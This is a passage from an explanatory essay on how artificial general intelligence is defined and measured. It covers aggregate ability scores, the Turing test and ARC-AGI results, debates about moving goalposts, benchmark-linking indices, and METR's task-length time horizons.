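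Graders score the systems by hand against task descriptions, and the published questions are only examples. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page lists results only for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. Todd expected GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, to do better, especially on memory when it runs in a harness, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. The 57% figure therefore describes only GPT-5 in 2025, and the models of late 2026 need new tests.

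### How far a strength can make up for a weakness

Adding up the points assumes that a strength in one ability fully makes up for an equal weakness in another, so that full marks in mathematics, for example, cancel out a zero in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory and be severely limited in practice, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

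Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores but changes how they combine. He uses a family of averages called generalised means:

M(*p*) = [ (*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n* ]^(1/*p*)

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores and *p* sets how far a strength can offset a weakness. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) average. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. The table compares an uneven system that scores 80 and 20 on two abilities with an even one that scores 50 on both, and then applies the same rules to the ten scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

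| Rule | 80 and 20 | 50 and 50 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 | 27 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 32 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

With the arithmetic mean, ten extra points raise the overall score by the same amount wherever a system gains them. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero, because multiplying by zero gives zero. The harmonic mean works like average speed over stretches of equal length, where one very slow stretch keeps the average low however fast the others are. If only the lowest score counts, higher scores elsewhere can't make up for it.

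The right rule depends on how tasks use the abilities. If a system answers separate questions that each need one ability, an arithmetic mean predicts what share it will get right. If a job needs every ability at every step, as running a six-month building project might, one missing ability can ruin it, so a stricter rule is more realistic. Real work includes both kinds, so no single rule suits all of it.

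Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this "coherence-based" measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. He used an earlier version of the underlying scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%. With the final version, GPT-5 gets about 23% on his measure. He also replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks, so he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true figure is zero.

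The measure correctly shows that GPT-5's abilities were very uneven, but it is much less stable than the arithmetic mean. If graders had given GPT-5 1% of the marks for memory storage instead of none, the arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 57.1%, while the geometric mean would have jumped from zero to 39% and the coherence-based measure from about 23% to 36%. No grader could reliably tell 1% from zero, so the two stricter measures are most sensitive where the scores are least precise.

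These scores also depend on how the abilities are divided. If memory storage and memory retrieval were a single ability, GPT-5 would score 4 out of 20 on it, or 20%, and the geometric mean would be 54% across nine abilities instead of zero across the original ten. Fourati finds the same effect within the ten scores. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing comes entirely from recognising speech and its own voice. It scored nothing for rhythm, musical judgment or telling speech sounds apart, so a geometric mean of those parts would be close to zero.

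Fourati argues that 24% is more believable than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's results on hard reasoning tests. For example, the strongest version of GPT-5 scores about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's test. This is weak support, since percentages on unrelated scales can match by accident. GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, averages 58% on 17 other benchmarks that Fourati also lists.

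A coherence-based score can penalise a missing ability only if the benchmarks test for it. On the same 17 benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, has an arithmetic mean of 72% and a coherence-based score of 67%. The two are close because its lowest score was 23% and none of the benchmarks tests whether a model can remember something from last week.

Each of these rules gives 100% to a system with full marks in every ability, and less to any other. The choice of rule therefore affects how far away AGI appears to be, but not whether a system has reached it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses the same kind of all-or-nothing requirement, setting separate minimum values for several measures at every level, so a high value on one can't make up for failing another. Minimum standards are clearer than an average for deciding whether a system qualifies, because everyone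 can see which one it failed.

### Weights and tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten abilities a weight of 10% to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 74%. If those three counted for only 5% each, it would fall to 48.5%.

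Some conclusions hold whatever weights are used. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5 also scores below 100% unless the eight abilities on which it lost marks all get zero weight. But a claim such as "more than halfway to AGI" depends on the weights, so the score can't support it, even though it seems to.

Replacing the tasks can change a model's score as much as changing the weights. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had put harder tests into its index, which now gives equal weight to agent tasks, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability. The best models scored 73 on the old version and 50 or below on the new one, though they were no less capable. A percentage on an index like this helps compare models given the same tests, but it doesn't measure how far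 they are from AGI.

### Whether tests for people suit machines

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes how abilities vary among people, and a test designed to isolate one ability in a person may measure something else in a machine. Asking for the date of a historical event tests a person's memory, but a model that can search the internet may look it up.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI in terms of matching people, so a list of human abilities is a natural checklist even if machines don't share people's mental structure. This reasoning works well for human-level AGI but less well for a general theory of machine intelligence, because the checklist leaves out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give the example of lidar, which senses distances with laser light. They expect AI systems to develop further abilities that fit no human category.

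It is harder to decide how to score a machine that reaches the same result by another route. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For instance, a model with no lasting memory can reread a huge record of past work at the start of each session. They object that this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

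If it does fail, a test lasting several weeks will reveal the failure. If it works, there is little reason to deny the system credit, since people also rely on diaries and notes. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit it is awkward that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison have the same tools as the machine.

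### What "human level" refers to

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" can't define AGI, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks to give them or way to combine the results. A reader of Todd's essay similarly pointed out that a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more again with mathematical software. Majumdar adds that people are not general in any formal sense, since they are good at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for but fail at large sums that any computer can do.

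In his view, a claim that an agent is AGI has no meaning until someone specifies the set of tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to measure success, and what resources the agent may use, such as time, computing power and tools. The agent's generality is then its average success, with common tasks counting for more. This is a weighted average like the Legg–Hutter score, except that the evaluator has to choose the weights openly.

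Majumdar derives two limits from this. A very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI. Suppose the standard is 95% success and a system just meets it. Replacing 1% of the tasks with ones it always fails lowers its success rate to 0.99 × 95%, or about 94%, so it no longer qualifies. This is a real danger for borderline systems, but when the standard is an average success rate, moving 1% of the weight can change the result by at most one percentage point. A system that succeeds 99% of the time would still qualify until more than 4% of the tasks had been replaced in this way.

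The other limit is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. An agent can't reliably certify itself either. This follows from well-known results in logic. But those results concern certainty about all possible programs, and ordinary testing aims for less. If a tester draws 300 tasks at random from an agreed set and a system fails none of them, the tester can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the tasks in that set.

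So Majumdar's argument counts against unqualified claims of AGI, but it leaves room for definitions that specify the tasks, their weights, the standard for success, and the tools and computing power a system may use. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the first three but say less about tools and computing power. Todd gives a practical reason to keep the human level as the threshold, even though it is partly arbitrary. AI with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, whereas AI that can do almost everything people can would be more like an addition to the workforce.

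In Google DeepMind's newer framework, Burnell and colleagues base "human level" on a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school and would be tested under the same conditions as the machine. The framework covers ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, the result is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The framework reports the ten percentages as a profile and does not combine them into one score.

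This reference group differs from the skilled adults in DeepMind's earlier levels, and it makes specialised tasks easier to pass. A system that writes legal contracts slightly better than the typical school leaver would score well, although no law firm would use it. The new framework partly guards against this by requiring tasks that test the limits of human ability, and by recommending separate tests for any job the system will do.

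In another respect, the new standard is higher than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample, but few people would themselves be above the median on all ten. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, roughly the figure for mental tests in people, only one person in 11 would be. If the faculties were unrelated, the figure would be one in 1,024. A machine that passes is therefore more evenly capable than most of the people it is compared with.

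Nobody could apply the full framework when it appeared in March 2026, because many of the tests did not exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and the profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle to create the missing tests.

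## Telling a moved goalpost from a corrected test

Researchers keep writing new tests of machine intelligence as machines pass the old ones, and some observers see this as a way of denying machines credit. Moving the goalposts means changing the criterion for success because a machine has met it. But a result can also show that the test was faulty, as when an examiner finds that candidates copied the answers from a poster on the wall. The two cases look alike because in both a machine passes and somebody then says passing wasn't enough.

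### The "AI effect"

Complaints that critics move the goalposts for machine intelligence date back to at least the 1970s. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in 1979 that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play checkers well, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking. Larry Tesler, a computer scientist, had put it more bluntly around 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Tesler explains on his website, in *CV: Adages and Coinages*, that he had in mind people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. For them, whatever a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence. Others later named this pattern the AI effect.

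People usually misquote Tesler as saying that *artificial* intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. That is a different claim, about the name of a research field, and a field can drop solved problems without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. Garson O'Toole, who traces quotations, gives an example in *Quote: As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore* (2024). Early AI researchers worked on programs for symbolic mathematics, such as factorising polynomials, and succeeded so well that the subject became part of the study of algorithms.

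The saying in O'Toole's title also concerns the label. Moshe Vardi attributed it to John McCarthy in a 2012 editorial in Communications of the ACM, and several well-known books later repeated the attribution. The earliest attribution O'Toole found dates from October 2011, just after McCarthy's death, so it is uncertain whether McCarthy said it.

A recent version of the charge does concern intelligence itself. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), Deni Béchard reports a friend's argument that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. The friend is probably right, but people then had conversed fluently only with other humans, who can also remember last week and learn a new job. They would have assumed that the machine could do these things too. Someone who later learns that a machine can converse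 fluently without these other abilities has a reason to withdraw the original judgment.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history of computer chess, describes how many people treated skill at chess as a strong sign of general intelligence for decades. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote more cautiously in *Programming a computer for playing chess* (1950) that success would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their concept of thinking.

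In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Davis recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that this had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

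In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov, then world champion, but lost the match. Hofstadter changed his mind after the first game, before Deep Blue won the May 1997 rematch by 3½ to 2½. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* (1996). He added that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as people can fly without flapping wings.

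Simon and the philosopher John Searle, interviewed for the same article, kept their earlier views. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. He admitted he was wrong about the date and about how much brute calculation would contribute, but he still called what Deep Blue did thinking. Searle compared it to a pocket calculator because he believed that human intelligence requires consciousness, a condition no chess result could have met. Of the three, only Hofstadter changed his criterion, and he said so openly. People who charge that "critics" keep moving the goalposts often combine one person's old standard with another person's new one.

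After the 1997 match, commentators dismissed Deep Blue for two reasons, but only one, its narrowness, was sound. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that this made the machine unintelligent, since it could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. Davis had noted that the earlier version couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?"

The other reason was that Deep Blue only searched "blindly" through millions of moves. McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of a single neuron. Anyone who disqualifies a machine because its steps look mechanical will have to disqualify every machine that people understand, and the brain too, once they understand it. A broader machine, however, could overcome the objection about narrowness.

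McCarthy was also unimpressed, but he proposed a better test. In *AI as Sport*, a 1997 review for *Science*, he compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. He wrote that champion programs needed many millions of times as much computation as a human player. He also predicted that people would play almost as well on an 8-by-32 board, because they divide a position into parts, while programs like Deep Blue could not search such a board deeply. He wanted tournaments to limit computation severely, perhaps to one second per move on a standard machine.

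Changing to a harder game would not have fixed the problem. After the 1996 match, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked The Spokesman-Review what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players between 2015 and 2017, but like Deep Blue, it could not talk about poetry.

### The Turing test

Turing's imitation game seemed to remedy this narrowness, since the judge can ask about anything. *Who are you?* (2026) describes his original version, in which a man pretends to be a woman and a judge exchanges messages with him and a real woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before.

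Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run the best-known modern trials. In their first, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, compared with 66% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen already wrote of the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence" when the machine still fell short of people.

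Their later trials, described in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), used a stricter design. The judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then had to say which one was human. A machine's win rate was the share of games in which the judge chose it as the human, so guessing would produce a rate of 50%. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and they played 1,023 games that counted. Some models received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

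| System | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person would have picked it as the human half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they were noticing a difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. A replication with 15-minute conversations used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Models also passed as human in these longer games, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026).

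The result is solid, but it is weak evidence of intelligence. GPT-4o can write programs and explain physics, yet without a persona it did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when it was told to play a slangy young introvert, an instruction that does not improve a model's ability to reason. Judges mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They most often cited writing style to explain their verdicts. Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

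A small trial can make passing easier. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a Finnish version of the test, although the organisers had expected the language and culture to expose it. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. This met the organisers' preregistered criterion that judges should do no better than chance. But even if judges could identify a machine 60% of the time, the result of a 36-game trial would usually not be statistically significant by the conventional standard. A criterion of this form therefore favours small trials unless it also sets a minimum number of games.

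### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles around his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. When Chollet published the set in 2019, he called it a work in progress and listed its weaknesses, including that nobody had established how well it measured what it was meant to measure.

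A weakness in the test soon showed up in a 2020 competition, where programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules solved about half of the hidden puzzles between them, although no single program came close to that. Chollet began work on a replacement in 2022. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the original test within the competition's cost limit, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a real advance but said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

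The second version appeared in March 2025. In *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), Chollet and colleagues explained that the first set was open to brute-force search, lacked careful measurements of human performance, and reused the same hidden puzzles for years, so information about them could leak. The new puzzles combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. The team tested them on more than 400 people and kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts. A typical participant solved about 60% of the puzzles they saw. The public version of o3 scored 3% on the new set, compared with about half on the original.

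The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, previewed the third version in July 2025, when the best models still scored below 20% on the second. It argued that fixed puzzles cannot test whether a system can explore, work out what the goal is and plan over many steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) therefore uses small games without instructions. The foundation reported that people could solve every game, while leading models scored below 1%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models' score also depends on how few actions they take, and no one person necessarily solved all the games. The gap closed quickly. That November, the foundation verified a 100% score for GPT-6.2 Astra in a harness adapted for OpenAI's models.

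The makers had reasons for each revision before machines passed the previous version. Even so, the low scores at launch are weaker evidence than they look, because if designers search for puzzles that people can do and current models can't, those models will score badly whether the remaining gap is large or small. Chollet's stopping rule is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He stated the rule openly, which counts in its favour, but it is demanding, because one persistent blind spot would disqualify a machine that outperformed people at everything else.

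### Questions to ask about a new criterion

Much depends on whether the people who proposed a test offered it as sufficient for intelligence or only as a sign of it. If a test is sufficient by definition, whoever passes it qualifies, and adding a condition afterwards moves the goalposts. A sign works like a symptom in medicine, which can turn out to have another cause. Its value as evidence depends on how likely a machine without general intelligence would be to pass:

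odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if general) / P(pass if narrow)

Suppose an observer gives a machine a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, or odds of 1 to 9, and assumes that a general machine would certainly pass a test. If a narrow machine would pass only one time in 100, a pass raises the odds to 100 to 9, or about 92%. Suppose the observer then learns that fast search is enough to pass, so a narrow machine would pass nine times in ten. The probability falls back to about 11%. Hofstadter reasoned this way about chess. Learning how Deep Blue had won justified the change. The same result from a program that could also discuss poetry would have called for a different response.

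Shannon offered chess as a good place to start and Chollet offered his puzzles as a research tool, though the "AGI" in the benchmark's name encouraged people to read more into it. Turing's test is harder to classify. He meant it to replace the question of whether machines can think, which suggests that passing was supposed to settle something. Someone who accepted it on those terms before 2025 and dropped it afterwards has moved a goalpost, unless they can say what they learned from the trials.

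It helps to check whether anyone had pointed out a test's flaw before a machine passed it. Chollet objected to the Turing test's unreliable judges in 2019, years before GPT-4.5 fooled them, so he can't have invented the objection to deny the model credit. But an early warning can't be a requirement, because some flaws only become visible when a machine exploits them. An essay from MIRI, an AI safety institute, gives driverless cars as an example. A researcher in the 1960s might have thought that a car could only drive itself through real traffic once AGI had arrived. Google instead relied on "cheats" that the researcher might not have imagined, such as mapping almost every road in precise detail beforehand.

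A new criterion for human-level intelligence should also be one that humans meet. Béchard writes in Scientific American that the concept of AGI came to require solving doctoral-level mathematics, writing prizewinning fiction and making fortunes on the stock market. Hardly anyone can do even one of these. Joscha Bach objects that today's models need too much data, and he also told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people. People fail that standard by definition, though it may be a good research goal. ARC-AGI is better in this respect because its makers tried the tasks on people first, although requiring that at least two people solved a task is a looser standard than requiring that most people can.

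The most informative check is to give a different task to the machine that passed. If the old test was good, the machine should also do well at the other things the test was supposed to indicate. Deep Blue did not. o3's score fell from about half on the first ARC set to 3% on harder puzzles of the same type, which shows that the first set was a poor guide even to those. But if a model does well on related tasks that nobody had prepared it for, a critic who still rejects the original result needs a better reason than the fact that the model passed.

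### When the goalposts move towards the machine

People can also lower a standard so that a machine meets it. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* points out that this was never his criterion for passing. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the Turing test because it had convinced a third of the judges. The organisers had treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark, and the boy's supposed age and nationality gave judges a reason to excuse his odd answers.

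Musser argues that after earlier successes such as chess and Go, the field redefined the boundary between people and machines to keep them apart, whereas AI companies pursuing AGI are now trying to erase it. A company can do this without announcing a new definition. It can compare its model with unskilled people instead of specialists, leave out physical work, or count tasks that the model completes only once in several attempts. Each choice may be defensible, but a company that makes it after seeing its model's results has moved the goalposts, just like a critic who adds a condition.

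The drift of "AGI" towards "superintelligence" makes the standard harder to meet, but it also makes modest claims sound larger. People who now use "AGI" to mean a machine that far surpasses humans would not count a system that met Gubrud's or Goertzel's original description. Yet a company can announce AGI based on an older, easier definition while the public and investors take it to mean that something superhuman has arrived. A speaker can prevent this by saying which level is meant, and a listener can ask whether the claim would still be true with "roughly human-level" in place of "AGI".

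### Vagueness close to the target

Arguments about what AGI means have grown as machines have improved. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, offered an explanation in June 2026, comparing the pursuit of AGI to a drive towards a region whose borders matter only on arrival. Someone driving from Madrid to the Alps can choose the right road without knowing exactly where the mountains begin. That question is hard to answer in the foothills, but the Alps still exist. By the same reasoning, a definition of AGI that was good enough in 2005 can become too vague to use without having been incoherent all along, though some people infer from the arguments that the idea never made sense.

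The comparison works as long as the competing definitions lie in roughly the same direction. In 2005, a machine that could do most jobs and one that learned as efficiently as a child may have looked like the same goal. They have turned out to be more different than that, since developers made language models very capable by training them on far more text than any child hears. If drivers discover that "the Alps" on their map covers two separate ranges, they need to choose one, and a more precise border around both won't help them.

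To avoid these disputes, testers have to fix more than the tasks, the comparison group and the pass mark before the test begins. The definition should state whether a pass would prove intelligence or only be a sign of it, so that nobody can reinterpret the result later. It should also cover everything the tester could adjust after seeing results. In Jones and Bergen's trials, that would include the prompt, the length of the conversation, the choice of judges and the number of games. LLaMa's win rate with the persona was below 50% among students and well above it among Prolific participants, so the choice of judges alone could change how its result looked.

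A definition can't anticipate every shortcut, so it also needs a rule for revision. One workable rule lets critics reject a passing result only if they can name the shortcut and show that the machine fails new tasks that people can do but where the shortcut doesn't work. Somebody other than the developer should write those tasks and keep them secret until the test.

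## Measuring progress when the end point is not agreed

A test with a pass mark set in advance can show whether a system counts as AGI under one definition. But people who reject one another's definitions still say that AI is getting closer to AGI, and the claim seems meaningful. It can mean that systems are improving, that they are improving at a certain speed, or that they are a certain distance from AGI. Similarly, doctors can agree that a patient is better than yesterday, and that her fever has dropped by a degree, without agreeing on what perfect health is. But they can't say how many days she is from recovery until they decide what counts as recovered.

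### Comparing without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare two options without knowing the best possible one. He was criticising political philosophers who begin by describing a perfectly just society. Opponents of slavery could see that abolition would make the world less unjust without agreeing on what perfect justice was. Knowing the best option also does not always settle a comparison between two others. Knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain does not help anyone compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley, and someone who thinks the Mona Lisa is the perfect picture still has to decide between a Picasso and a Dalí.

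One option can be more like the ideal than another and still be worse. Sen gives the example of a person who prefers red wine to white, but prefers either to a mixture of the two. The mixture is more like red wine than white wine is, yet she likes it least. The same problem arises with some definitions of AGI. In Turing's imitation game, for example, superhuman arithmetic counts against a machine. Anyone who defines AGI as resemblance to people therefore can't count every gain in ability as progress.

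People can compare two mountains without referring to Everest because both have a height. Realists and pluralists disagree about whether minds have a similar single measure. Sen's approach doesn't require one. He accepts a ranking where people with different values agree on it, and leaves it incomplete where they don't.

### Measuring before defining

The history of temperature suggests that people can start measuring something before they can define it. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes a circular problem that early investigators faced. To use mercury in a thermometer, they had to know that it expands evenly as it gets hotter, but they needed a thermometer to check that.

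Investigators solved this problem in stages. Touch was accurate enough to show that a column of liquid usually stands higher in things that feel hotter. They could then use the column to correct touch. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, but the column stands at the same height both times. They added numbers by marking fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, and then found that this point varied with air pressure and even with the vessel.

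Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings between the fixed points. When mercury stood at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, alcohol stood at about 44 and water at about 26. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault looked for the type of thermometer whose copies agreed best with one another, and chose air over mercury. Lord Kelvin defined temperature theoretically only after this work, and physicists then had to connect his definition to real instruments. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage relies on the one before it and then corrects it.

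AI researchers can hope for something similar, with users' impressions in place of touch and benchmarks in place of the first instruments. That hope depends on whether intelligence is one quantity, as temperature turned out to be. If two objects each exchange no heat with a third when they touch it, they exchange none with each other. This law makes it possible to predict which way heat will flow between any two objects from a single number for each, but nobody has found a comparable law for minds.

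Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different values for how much hotter one bath was than another, but both showed the same bath as hotter. Water could give a different order, since it shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees Celsius, but investigators could discard it because the other liquids gave the same order. Benchmarks sometimes rank models in different orders. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles and on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and found that a model with a higher ARC score did not necessarily do better on LMArena. It isn't obvious which of these two tests to discard.

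The order of models is much more consistent on the popular benchmarks, as the strong general factor shows, so the comparison with temperature may still hold. The eventual measure could instead resemble a consumer price index. There is no single "price of things", but the index is useful because statisticians publish which goods they include and how much each counts.

### Agreement across definitions

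The most cautious way to measure progress is to accept a comparison only when every definition gives the same result. System C, which scored 0.95 at chess and 0.8 at translation, ranks above A (0.9 and 0.2) and B (0.5 and 0.7) under every definition. A and B stay unranked relative to each other, because A leads only if chess has more than five-ninths of the weight.

Partial agreement about the weights can extend the ranking. If one person gives chess 60% of the weight and another gives it 90%, both still put A ahead of B. A group that wants to track progress can therefore start by comparing its members' weights, and may find that some of their disputes don't affect the ranking.

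This method can show that systems are improving, but it gives little indication of how much. C's lead over A is 0.05 if only chess matters and 0.6 if only translation does, so observers who value the tasks differently can disagree about whether the improvement is small or large.

Requiring a new model to do no worse than the old one on any test also becomes less reliable as the number of tests grows. Suppose the new model is better at everything, but because of random error it has only a 95% chance of scoring higher on any one test. If the errors are independent, it will score higher on all of ten tests about 60% of the time, and on all of fifty only 8% of the time. Testers can count small differences as ties, but they may then overlook a small real loss. Higher scores on every test also don't show whether a model has improved at an ability that a definition requires, such as long-term memory,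 if none of the tests measure it.

### Linking benchmarks on one scale

Comparing systems test by test requires them to have taken the same tests. Over several years this rarely happens, which is why most of Krakauer's table was empty. Ho and colleagues dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by using a formula familiar from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

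*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This can put two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. Schools use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different exam papers with some questions in common.

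Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so the index rose by 20 points in about 14 months. The index has no maximum, and only the differences between scores are informative.

The formula also shows that scores become less sensitive to capability as a benchmark saturates. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an *α* of 0.1, a rise in capability from 130 to 150 lifts the expected score from 27% to 73%, but an equal rise from 170 to 190 lifts it only from 95% to 99%. Small scoring errors near the top therefore cause large errors in estimated capability. The difference between 50% and 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, and the difference between 98% and 99% to 7 points, so a few questions with wrong answer keys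 could create the appearance of months of progress or hide months of real progress. Linking helps only while some benchmark in the collection is still hard enough to separate the best models.

Epoch AI says that in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That claim has the same weakness as the belief that mercury expands evenly. Someone could stretch the upper half of the capability scale, adjust the curves to match, and predict exactly the same test scores. The models would stay in the same order, but the recent gains would look larger. The data are therefore much better evidence of which model is ahead than of whether progress is speeding up.

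Measuring capability with a single number also assumes that intelligence is one kind of thing, which pluralists deny. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and a model can score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. A highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very good in its own field. Scores can also be biased, because companies may report only the benchmarks on which their models do well. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

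### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that needs less explaining, the time a task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete self-contained tasks that a computer can score. It takes a type of average of their successful times, and relies on estimates where it has no good times. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

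P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *β* is the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If an agent's 50% horizon is eight hours, its 80% horizon is two hours when *β* is 1 and 30 minutes when *β* is 0.5.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of anybody's job, because METR's testers start from written instructions, like a new hire, whereas an experienced employee already knows the project.

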